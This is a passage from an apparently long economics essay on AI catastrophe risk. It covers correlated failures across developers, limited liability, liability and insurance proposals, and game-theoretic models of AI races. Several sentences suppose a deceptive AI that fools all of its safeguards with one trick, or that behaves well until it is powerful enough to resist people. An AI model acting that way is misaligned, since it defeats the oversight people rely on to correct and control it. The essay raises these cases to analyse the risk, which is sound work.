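| One coin kills both or neither | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Flipping a separate coin for each of two people to decide whether they die is fairer than choosing one of them to die, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. A planner who prefers the coin flips because they are fairer must therefore accept uncertainty about how many people die.

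Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this is seldom true of real catastrophes. If a single coin flip decides which of two people dies, their risks are equal and they can't both die, so risk equity no longer conflicts with catastrophe aversion. They also proved that, when two people's individual risks are fixed, increasing the correlation between those risks always raises the chance that both die.

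They also worked out when equalizing two risks makes the outcome more catastrophic. Suppose one person has a 50% risk of dying, another has a 25% risk, and the risks are independent, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. If a policy changes each person's risk to 37.5% and the risks stay independent, the chance that both die rises to 14.1%. It stays at 12.5% only if the new risks have a correlation of about −0.07. Any higher correlation makes the outcome more catastrophic than before.

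An AI that might kill everyone is like a single coin toss that kills both of two people or neither. Everyone faces the same risk, but no other arrangement with the same average death toll is more catastrophic. So the fact that everyone shares the risk equally doesn't answer the objection that a project gambles with humanity's survival.

Technology can make everyday risks more equal and more closely linked at the same time. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars. It would narrow the gap between good and bad drivers, but a software bug could crash every car on the same day. If billions of people relied on the same few AI models for medical advice and transport, their risks could change in the same way.

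The evidence on whether people are catastrophe-averse is mixed. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports a test of Keeney's ideas that compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each member. With independent risks in a large group, nobody dies 37% of the time and at least two people die 26% of the time. The results suggested that most people were averse to catastrophe rather than drawn to equity. But Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed work in psychology and economics and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

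There is also a good moral argument against giving disasters extra weight in ordinary safety policy. If the same budget could prevent either 100 expected deaths in scattered accidents or 80 in rare disasters, the extra weight might result in 20 more expected deaths. This argument is much weaker for extinction, which would leave nobody to rebuild.

The size of the extra weight can matter a great deal. If badness rose with the square of the share of people killed, a 1% chance of extinction would be as bad as the certain death of a tenth of humanity, whereas it would take a 10% chance if badness were proportional to that share.

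### Uncertain hazards and safe records

In Jones's simpler model, the AI has a known extinction hazard of 1% a year. Surviving the first 39 years therefore doesn't change the estimated risk in the 40th, and the chance of surviving all 40 is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Now suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2% a year and stays the same every year. The average is still 1%, but the chance of surviving all 40 years is (1 + e^(−0.8))/2, or 72%.

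The difference arises because the risks in different years are no longer independent. All of the worlds with a harmless AI survive the 40 years, but only 45% of the worlds with a dangerous one do. People who are alive after 40 years should therefore assign a probability of 0.5/0.725, or 69%, to their AI being harmless, and expect a hazard of about 0.6% in the following year. Treating the average hazard as a known constant overstates the risk of long exposure, and the error grows with time.

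It can also change how long Jones's planners would run the AI if they had to choose in advance:

| Annual hazard | Survival over 40 years | Survival over 100 years | Years of AI, log utility | Years of AI, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, known | 67% | 37% | 40 | 4.5 |
| 0.5% or 1.5%, equal odds | 68% | 41% | 56 | 4.6 |
| 0 or 2%, equal odds | 72% | 57% | no limit | 5.0 |

In the bottom row, the log planner never switches the AI off, although the total risk of extinction approaches 50%. This is because an AI that people have survived for a long time is probably harmless, and log utility keeps rising with consumption. The planner with γ = 2 runs the AI only half a year longer, because most of the benefit from growth comes early, before survival is much evidence that the AI is safe. Uncertainty about the hazard is therefore a strong argument for running the AI longer only if people value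 enormous wealth very highly.

The argument also requires the AI to stay the same. Suppose developers replace it every year, and each new model is independently as likely to have a hazard of 0 as one of 2%. Survival over 40 years falls back to 67%, and a safe year with one model is no evidence about the next. Actual models fall between these two cases. They share many methods with their predecessors, so an old model's record is some evidence about a new one, but developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't.

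Even if the AI never changed, a safe record would take a long time to become convincing. Three safe years would raise the probability that the AI is harmless from 50% to only 51.5%, and reaching 90% would take 110 years. Similarly, if each new model had a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe, developers would still have about a 5% chance of releasing ten in a row safely. Ten safe releases therefore rule out very high risks, but not lower risks that most people would still find intolerable.

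Danger can also grow while the safety record stays clean. A weak model that would cause a catastrophe if it were more capable has the same record as a harmless one until developers make it stronger. Small incidents and deliberate tests can reveal more than the absence of catastrophe does, although different tests may miss the same problems.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A regulator checking a new drug for liver damage knows what liver damage looks like and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. For frontier AI, nobody can write a complete list of what might go wrong. The paper divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but never seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only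 on past disasters gives the last two groups a probability of zero.

They propose that one group should write detailed scenarios and insurance specialists should separately estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. One official exercise required them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues' model suggests that repeating such exercises would give better estimates than history alone, and might also curb exaggerated fears by making people spell out how a disaster would happen.

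The probabilities would still be guesses, and the mathematics reintroduces some independence assumptions. The simplest insurance model, which is the starting point, assumes that disasters arrive at a constant rate and that the size of each loss is independent of how often losses occur. A jump in AI capability could make disasters both more frequent and larger, so multiplying the average number of disasters by the average loss would understate the expected total loss.

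### Failures across developers

Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of a disastrous AI failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If a single shared flaw would make all ten fail together, the chance is 2%. The expected number of failures is 0.2 in both cases, but with a shared flaw they all happen at once. Someone who assumes independence may therefore greatly overstate the chance of at least one failure.

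But independence also protects people if a catastrophe takes more than one failure. The other developers' systems might help people contain the damage from a single failure, as Amodei hopes well-built AI will. The table shows how the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of failures needed. In the middle column, each developer has a separate 1% risk and all ten share another 1% risk.

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | All risks separate | Half separate, half shared | All risk shared |
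|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Two | 1.6% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Three | 0.09% | 1.0% | 2% |
| All ten | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1.0% | 2% |

If one rogue system could end the world, the risk in the table is highest when developers have separate weaknesses. If three systems would have to fail, the risk is more than 20 times as high when developers share a weakness as when their weaknesses are separate, and even a half-shared risk removes most of the protection that separate weaknesses provide.

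Developers could share weaknesses if they train similar models on similar data, or use one company's AI to help build another's. Amodei's Race to the Top could add to the problem, because companies that copy a safety method also copy any flaw in it. Copying can still be worthwhile. Suppose a common method halves each developer's risk from 2% to 1%, but any failure would then affect all of them at once. The chance of catastrophe would be 1% however many failures it takes to cause one. That is an improvement if one or two failures are enough, but not if it takes three.

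In the earlier example, five companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk was 4.9%, and it fell by almost a full percentage point if one company stopped. If the five risks have a single shared cause, the total is 1%, and one company stopping changes nothing. Each company could then truthfully claim that its own system added no risk, even though stopping all five would remove the danger. Marginal risk analysis would therefore be least useful when the developers' weaknesses were most alike.

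In the replacement example, a careful company's 10% risk and a rival's 20% risk combined to give 28%, because the two were independent. If every flaw that could make the careful company's system fail would make the rival's fail too, the total would be 20%. Joining would then add two percentage points to the 18% risk from staying out, not ten. (The companies' decisions also depend on one another. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophe that would hit all the racers equally drops out of each one's decision about when to deploy.)

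Shared causes also reduce the value of the evidence. If ten companies with clean records all rely on the same untested assumption, their records provide little more reassurance than one company's would. Comparing developers in pairs may also not reveal the chance that they all fail. Bernard and colleagues constructed three events, each with a 50% chance, that are uncorrelated in pairs but never all happen together. If the three were fully independent, they would all happen one time in eight.

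Safeguards within a single company raise the same issue. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.1% if their failures were independent. If a deceptive model could fool all three with the same trick, they might together miss 10%. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates can therefore give an estimate that is a hundred times too low.

A shared cause sometimes matters less. Growiec and Prettner's example of a 19% extinction risk gave each answer to four questions a 50% probability. Suppose instead that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that each of the three bad answers after it arrives (a takeover, a conflict of goals and a failure to correct them) has a probability of 20% in the easy case and 80% in the hard case. The extinction risk rises only to 21%. A takeover is now more likely to coincide with a conflict of goals, but that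 conflict and the failure to correct it, either of which would make a takeover fatal, are also more likely to occur together.

### Several catastrophes

Governments usually compare the costs and benefits of one project at a time. This works for small projects, such as a dam on one river. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that it can fail for large catastrophes, even if they strike independently, because preventing one changes how much money people have left and how much they need it.

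In their simplest example, people consume 1 unit now, and two future disasters will each halve their later consumption unless someone prevents them. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40% of their consumption in both periods to prevent one disaster. If it were the only disaster, they would give up 33%. The second disaster would make them poorer, so the consumption they would save by preventing the first matters more to them. They would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% they would give up if the two separate amounts were added.

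Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worth 40%, so it passes when tested separately. Total utility is −5 if people do nothing, −4.62 if they prevent one disaster and −4.73 if they prevent both, so they should prevent just one. After paying for that, they would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs.

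Martin and Pindyck's full model has disasters that strike at random and can recur. For each one, let w be the share of consumption that people would give up to prevent it, and t the share that prevention actually costs. They define

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − t)^(1−γ) − 1

The best set of disasters to prevent is the one with the highest score, where the score is

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

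The benefits of preventing several disasters add up while the costs multiply, so starting with the best project and working down the list can give the wrong answer. In one example with γ = 2, preventing disaster X is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of it, while preventing either Y or Z is worth 37.5% and costs 20%.

| Disasters prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Y only | 1.28 |
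| X only | 1.33 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |

Anyone who could prevent only one of X, Y and Z should choose X. But the best plan is to prevent Y and Z and not X. Someone who started with X would never find that plan by adding projects. With log utility, the separate tests would give the right answer.

Martin and Pindyck also tried rough numbers for seven dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and floods. With γ = 2, preventing each of them was worth more than it cost, but the best plan left out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With γ = 4, the best plan included climate catastrophe and left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They describe the estimates as speculative, so the list is not a guide to policy. But the results show that curvature can change which dangers to address, as well as how much to spend on them.

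AI wasn't among the seven, but the same problem affects estimates of what to spend on AI safety. Jones's simulations covered AI alone and gave an average optimal spending of 8.1% of GDP a year. A society that also had to pay for large programmes against pandemics and nuclear war could find the last few percent of AI spending much harder to afford.

AI could also change the other risks, for example by helping terrorists design a virus or helping scientists stop one. Martin and Pindyck's framework allows for policies that reduce several dangers at once, and for projects that make good events more likely. An AI project might need to be modeled in both ways.

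In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption, valuing a life at seven times lifetime consumption. With γ = 2, a pandemic that killed 5% of people would be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. They find that people should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption to prevent future pandemics, partly because economic disasters are also possible. Each danger makes preventing the other more valuable, but preventing both is worth less than the sum of the two separate values.

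They model pandemics and economic disasters as independent, though they note that major wars have caused both mass death and economic collapse. They also count a pandemic that kills 10% of people as twice as bad as one that kills 5%, so their model doesn't include catastrophe aversion.

Part of the result reverses when the other risks are also extinction risks. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and all other causes together carry an independent 10% risk. Eliminating the AI risk raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%. If the other causes carried a 50% risk, eliminating the AI risk would raise it only from 45% to 50%. Protection from AI is less likely to matter when something else may cause extinction anyway, whereas an economic disaster leaves people poorer and more anxious to avoid further losses.

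On the other hand, people who will probably die anyway have less reason to save money, so they will pay more for each percentage point of safety. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. If society paid for AI safety only after all the dangers had passed, the two effects would cancel exactly, and the other risks wouldn't affect how much people should be willing to pay. But safety researchers need the money beforehand, so a society that expects something else to destroy it soon has less reason to fund them.

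## Private payoffs: limited liability and races between firms

The decision-maker so far has mostly been a planner who counts everybody's gains and losses. A company's shareholders count only their own, and the law limits how much they can lose.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion can take a gamble with an even chance of earning another $200 billion or doing $200 billion of harm to other people. The average result is zero, so a risk-averse person who faced both outcomes in full would refuse. But the company can pay only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, and under limited liability the victims can't collect the rest from its shareholders. The shareholders end up with either $300 billion or nothing, which averages $150 billion. The gamble makes them $50 billion richer on average, at the victims' expense.

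Limited liability gives shareholders what economists call a convex payoff. They benefit fully from gains but their losses are capped, so a wider spread of outcomes benefits them even if the firm's average outcome stays the same.

An AI catastrophe could cause damages greater than the value of even the largest companies. According to the Associated Press, investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. At $10 million a life, damages for about 175,000 deaths would equal that value. Under limited liability, any further deaths Anthropic caused would cost its shareholders nothing more.

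The table is based on the assumptions that a risky step would double the value of such a company if it succeeded, that every dollar counts equally, and that courts would make the company pay for all the harm it caused, up to what it could afford.

| Deaths if the step fails | Shareholders' cutoff | Society's cutoff if only shareholders gain | Society's cutoff if others gain nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
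| 50,000 | 78% | 78% | 97% |
| 175,000 | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 million | 50% | 8% | 47% |
| 100 million | 50% | 0.17% | 1.7% |

The last column matters because customers usually get much of the benefit from a new technology. A company that captures only a tenth of the gains is too cautious about disasters that would kill fewer than 1.75 million people and too bold about larger ones. Limited liability is therefore mainly a problem for the worst catastrophes.

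The table shows only the financial interests of shareholders and managers. They also have consciences, reputations to protect and a fear of prison, so few would accept a coin flip with two million lives at stake.

Employees who own shares have a similar conflict. Suppose a successful step would raise everyone's consumption by 1% but double the consumption of the company's staff. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, an ordinary citizen who considered only their own prospects would accept a risk of death of about 0.17%, while an employee would accept 8%. At a risk of 2%, the employee would gain from a project they would oppose if they worked elsewhere.

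### Making companies pay for more of the harm

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that one estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and that an AI system might help someone spread a worse virus. The $16 trillion is about nine times Anthropic's first-day value. Victims might not be able to recover even the company's full value, because an AI company's value consists largely of expected profits, which could vanish on the day of the disaster.

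There is good evidence that the judgment-proof problem affects behaviour in other industries. In a 2019 paper, Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers cut production and did much less environmental damage. Most large producers didn't change, because they already had enough at stake to be careful. No AI company could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars, so even the largest have the same weak incentive to be careful that small producers had before the rule.

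The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay for disasters that could have happened. Suppose an AI agent did $100 million of harm, and a court found that the same behaviour had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm from the larger disaster is $10 billion, so the company would owe $10 billion in punitive damages on top of the $100 million. It could pay that, and it would have a reason to prevent similar failures.

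*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes four objections. The idea would need a major change in American law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents linked to the largest risks may be hard to find. Courts would be inconsistent in estimating how closely an accident is linked to those risks, and companies might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety. For loss of control, the difficulty of finding small accidents seems the most serious objection, because an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist people would cause no small accidents beforehand for courts to punish.

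Compulsory insurance would charge companies before anything went wrong. An insurer could lower the premium for careful developers, inspect their work and refuse to cover reckless ones. It could also pay for research, as American car insurers do through an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Some insurers have also underpriced their policies to win customers or helped clients hide information.

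Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, equivalent to 2,000 lives at $10 million each. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that being judgment-proof was not the industry's main problem, and doubted that Altman or Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. In mid-2025 Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, so a $20 billion bill could still have ruined it. By its first day of trading, the same bill was about 1% of its value. This growth strengthens Trout's point about insurable disasters, but it doesn't show that limited liability is harmless when the loss would be $10 trillion.

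Trout sees more promise in an insurer's power to inspect and coordinate. He would require the major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single insurer they own jointly. This insurer could fund safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone, and protect the whole industry from one member's accident.

For risks that nobody can insure, Trout (2024) proposes a government fee on each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the danger in a survey. To encourage honesty, they would be paid more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. The government could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee, so that companies couldn't reduce their fees by understating the danger.

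Such a fee works even for extinction, since the company pays in advance, but it would be very large. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of $80 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output. Charging the full amount would effectively ban development, and any lower fee would cover only part of the expected loss.

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If one company caused more harm than it could pay for, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals, share safety tools with them and press the careless ones to improve. Companies understand one another's technology better than regulators do and can act faster.

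If rivals had to help pay for the harm a company caused, that company might take more risks. Friedman replies that rivals could be made to pay only after the responsible company had spent everything it owned. That largely removes the extra moral hazard, but the responsible company still can't lose more than it can today. Its own incentives therefore improve only if its rivals have some way to restrain it.

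The shares might also reward the wrong things. Friedman suggests basing them partly on computing power, model size and revenue, none of which measures how careful a company is. American nuclear operators once paid the government a fee based on each plant's power output, and Trout points out that this gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. The pool could also shrink when victims needed it most, if investors pulled out of every AI company after a disaster.

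### Racing by cutting safety

A fine can't deter shareholders who expect to die in the catastrophe. Limited liability can't explain why they would risk their own lives, but competition might. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI, and the chance that it avoids disaster equals its level of safety.

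The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0, the team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at 1, it considers that success no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader has an advantage of Δ, and the enmity between them is e. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and its chance of a safe victory would then be about s − Δ. If it loses, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). It will therefore undercut the leader if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which means s is greater than Δ/e. The safest level at which the leader can still win is Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower.

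With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 40%, and at an enmity of 0.3 the risk disappears. If the teams are level, any enmity makes disaster certain, because neither team can take more precautions without falling behind.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model by having firms promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. Sharing makes losing the race less bad, much as lower enmity does. But it can't remove every reason for enmity, because a government that fears a rival's military power won't be satisfied with a share of the profits.

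Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made the risk depend on how a team develops its AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of competitors affects that choice. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people across most intellectual work, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms share the industry's resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

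They also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. As an invented example, suppose a safe win is worth 10 to a firm and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. At a 5% risk, winning is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If extra competitors lead everyone to cut safety until the risk is 15%, winning is worth −6.5, and the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But losing to an equally dangerous rival is worth −15, so the firm keeps racing.

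Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), arguing that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part. Friedman quotes Musk as saying of AI, "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

This could explain why company leaders ask for regulation while they race. A common rule would improve their own payoffs, so they could sincerely want one without being altruistic. But limiting every company's resources might not reduce the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of extra resources on the risk reverses at the critical market size, and that with only a few firms, more resources can make AGI safer.

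### When a larger catastrophe doesn't deter

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion by looking only at the final decision to deploy. Two players have each nearly built an AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I, and it works safely with probability π. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. The player who deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the prize:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

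Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player who expects the other to deploy compares these two lines. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however terrible D is.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the chance of safety is 80% and deployment costs 1. The table shows how large the prize must be under different standards.

| Smallest prize that justifies deployment | D = 20 | D = 200 |
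|---|---|---|
| To a player who expects its rival to deploy | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| To a player deciding alone | 6.25 | 51.25 |
| To a planner who counts both players' losses | 11.25 | 101.25 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the suicide region, because players there deploy an AGI they expect to make them worse off. The gap widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan therefore predicts that a smaller AI disaster, which many people hope would serve as a warning, wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

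Players have more reason to race if they believe their own AGI is safer than their rival's. If a player thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 75%, that difference is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 when D is 20. This covers the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even without a prize. Under these beliefs, a larger D speeds up the race. This is the most dangerous form of the replacement argument, since each player can believe that its own AGI is the safer one.

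The cancellation depends on expecting the rival to deploy. With a prize of 2 and a D of 20, the leader gets −3.4 and the follower gets −4, so racing is the better of two bad options. But if neither deploys, both get 0. A player who trusted its rival to wait would also wait, and a larger D would give it more reason to do so. Tan acknowledges that other researchers have found stable cooperation before a race begins, but assumes that this race is already under way. The model shows that fear of a catastrophe can't stop a player who is sure its rival will deploy, but not that players must be sure of this.

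Tan's first remedy is a penalty that falls only on the leader, so that it doesn't cancel out. In the winner-takes-all case, a penalty of 2D after an unsafe deployment (40 if D = 20) would make the leader as cautious as the planner. If D were the cost of global ruin, no company could pay the penalty and nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that companies deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

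That arrangement would need less money than Tan's formula suggests. In the formula, a company pays the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance here. If the company lost its deposit for any uncertified deployment, a deposit of 8 would deter it as much as a 20% chance of losing 40. A deposit large enough for a global catastrophe would still be enormous, but even a smaller deposit would raise the prize needed to justify deployment.

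The second remedy is to share the prize. The follower's share has to be at least

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With D = 20, this is 4/9, or 44%. It approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse, but never exceeds half. At exactly half, neither player gains anything by going first. Rivals would have to believe that the winner would hand over nearly half of the most valuable technology in history, and the winner might not keep a promise made before the race.

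### When danger makes firms slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that enough danger can stop a race. In their model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed, and each can respond to what the other does. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and preparation, rises at a fraction g of full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

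A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, two firms that race together gain (1 − g)(α − β) in extra profit growth over two firms that keep pace with safety, which advances at a fraction g of full speed. If the hazard is larger than this gain, both firms would rather go slowly together. A firm whose rival always races gives up more by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because the rival keeps gaining on it. If the hazard exceeds this larger amount, a firm in the lead still does better to slow down for a while.

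Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 20%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Below a hazard of 10% a year, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 10% and 20%, they may race or go slowly, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 20%, racing from every starting point is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms then give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would be 4% and 8%.

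High danger doesn't guarantee a pause, however. With a hazard of 25% a year and profits discounted at 25%, two evenly matched firms following Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy would pause for up to about two and a half years to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, they would keep racing, because too much of the profit and danger would come before it caught up.

Restraint is harder when firms can see only the models their rivals have deployed, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. In the same example, firms could sustain a safe pace at a hazard of 15% a year if new models stayed hidden for less than about four years. At 11%, the limit would be about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track companies' internal progress.

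Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it uses what it knows about its rivals to judge how far it must cut safety to win. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival that speeds up, and they need information to know when to do so.

### Why the models disagree

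Tan models two selfish players who would suffer the same catastrophe, as do Fudenberg and Koh. They reach different conclusions because their models differ in what the players can do and what happens to the one that falls behind.

| Assumption | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| What a player chooses | Whether to deploy, once and irreversibly | A speed, which it can change at any time |
| What the follower gets | Almost nothing | Continuing profits and a chance to catch up |
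| What happens if one player holds back | Its rival deploys, with the same danger | The danger falls if that player was ahead, until its rival overtakes it |

In Tan's model, a follower that gives up the prize gets no safety in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses gives up some profit but gets a safer period, and its rival may then have its own reasons to cooperate. The size of the danger matters to a player's choice when that choice can change the danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's.

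The first two assumptions in Fudenberg and Koh's model are closer to the present AI industry. Companies release one AI model after another, and several earn large revenues without having the best one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training this year. But there are more than two companies, so a leader that paused might soon be overtaken.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests that one company's restraint might achieve little. In its model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on research that makes AI more capable. A faster company has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but takes into account only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would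 extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one company adopted the slower pace, the others would reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%.

The 6% figure requires companies to almost stop capability research. The common rule leaves only 0.06% of computing power for it, because Gan's companies lose just 3% a year from delay and the model leaves out what customers lose by waiting. Gan also chose the strength of competition to reproduce the assumed racing speed, so the model can't be used to prove that competition is why companies move so fast. The finding that one company acting alone has little effect is more believable, since the other two would still be racing.

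Safety audits might not slow the companies either. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and independent audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, and the risk would fall further if the companies didn't respond by racing faster.

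Fudenberg and Koh also assume, too optimistically, that a hidden model creates no danger until a company deploys it, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. A company could secretly break an agreement and cause a catastrophe before its rivals had anything to respond to.

Tan's assumptions could become more realistic later. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and nobody could undo the decision to use it. Tan expects good monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from that point, but to trigger a sprint once one side gets close. Companies that foresee this sprint have a reason to hurry now, so that they start it with a lead.

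Even under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, the danger has to be very high before profit-seeking firms slow down. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade corresponds to a steady hazard of just over 1% a year, and the AI Futures Project's scenario corresponds to 92% a year. In the example above, firms can't sustain a safe pace if the hazard is below 10% a year, while Jones's planner would refuse to switch on an AI that brought 10% growth if its hazard was above 1.67%. If the hazard was between 1.67% and 10%, firms would therefore race to build an AI that the planner would refuse to switch on.

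## Waiting, learning and limits on the pace of development

A planner who refuses to switch on a dangerous AI this year can reconsider next year, when people may understand it better or have made it safer. Most of the models so far leave out this option and compare building the AI with never building it, although the real decision is often when to build it and how fast.

### The value of keeping a choice open

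Suppose a society can use an AI for two periods. The AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 20% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period, for a net loss of 3. Its expected value is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 a period, so a risk-neutral planner who had to choose now between using it in both periods and never using it would adopt it and expect a total of 0.4.

Now suppose adoption is irreversible, but everyone will learn after the first period whether the AI is harmful. A planner who waits will adopt it only if it is harmless, which has an 80% chance, so the expected payoff in the second period is 0.8. Waiting gives up an expected 0.2 in the first period but avoids getting stuck with a harmful AI. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value, and it exists even if the planner is not risk-averse. In this example, the planner should wait unless the second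 period matters less than a third as much as the first.

Waiting has no option value if it teaches people nothing, and little if they can easily switch the AI off again. It also matters whether people have to use the AI to discover the harm. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that they do, and that the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted the AI. With the numbers above, the best plans and their expected values are:

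| How people find out about the harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| They never do | Adopt everywhere (0.4) | Adopt everywhere (0.4) |
| By waiting | Adopt everywhere (1.0) | Wait (0.8) |
| By using the AI | Adopt everywhere (1.0) | Adopt in two thirds of the economy (0.47) |

### Learning by waiting or by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their example, AI has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. If a disaster comes, half of the industries using AI can't give it up, and the damage is one to five times what they produce.

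The model's planner is risk-neutral but still introduces AI gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when AI improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

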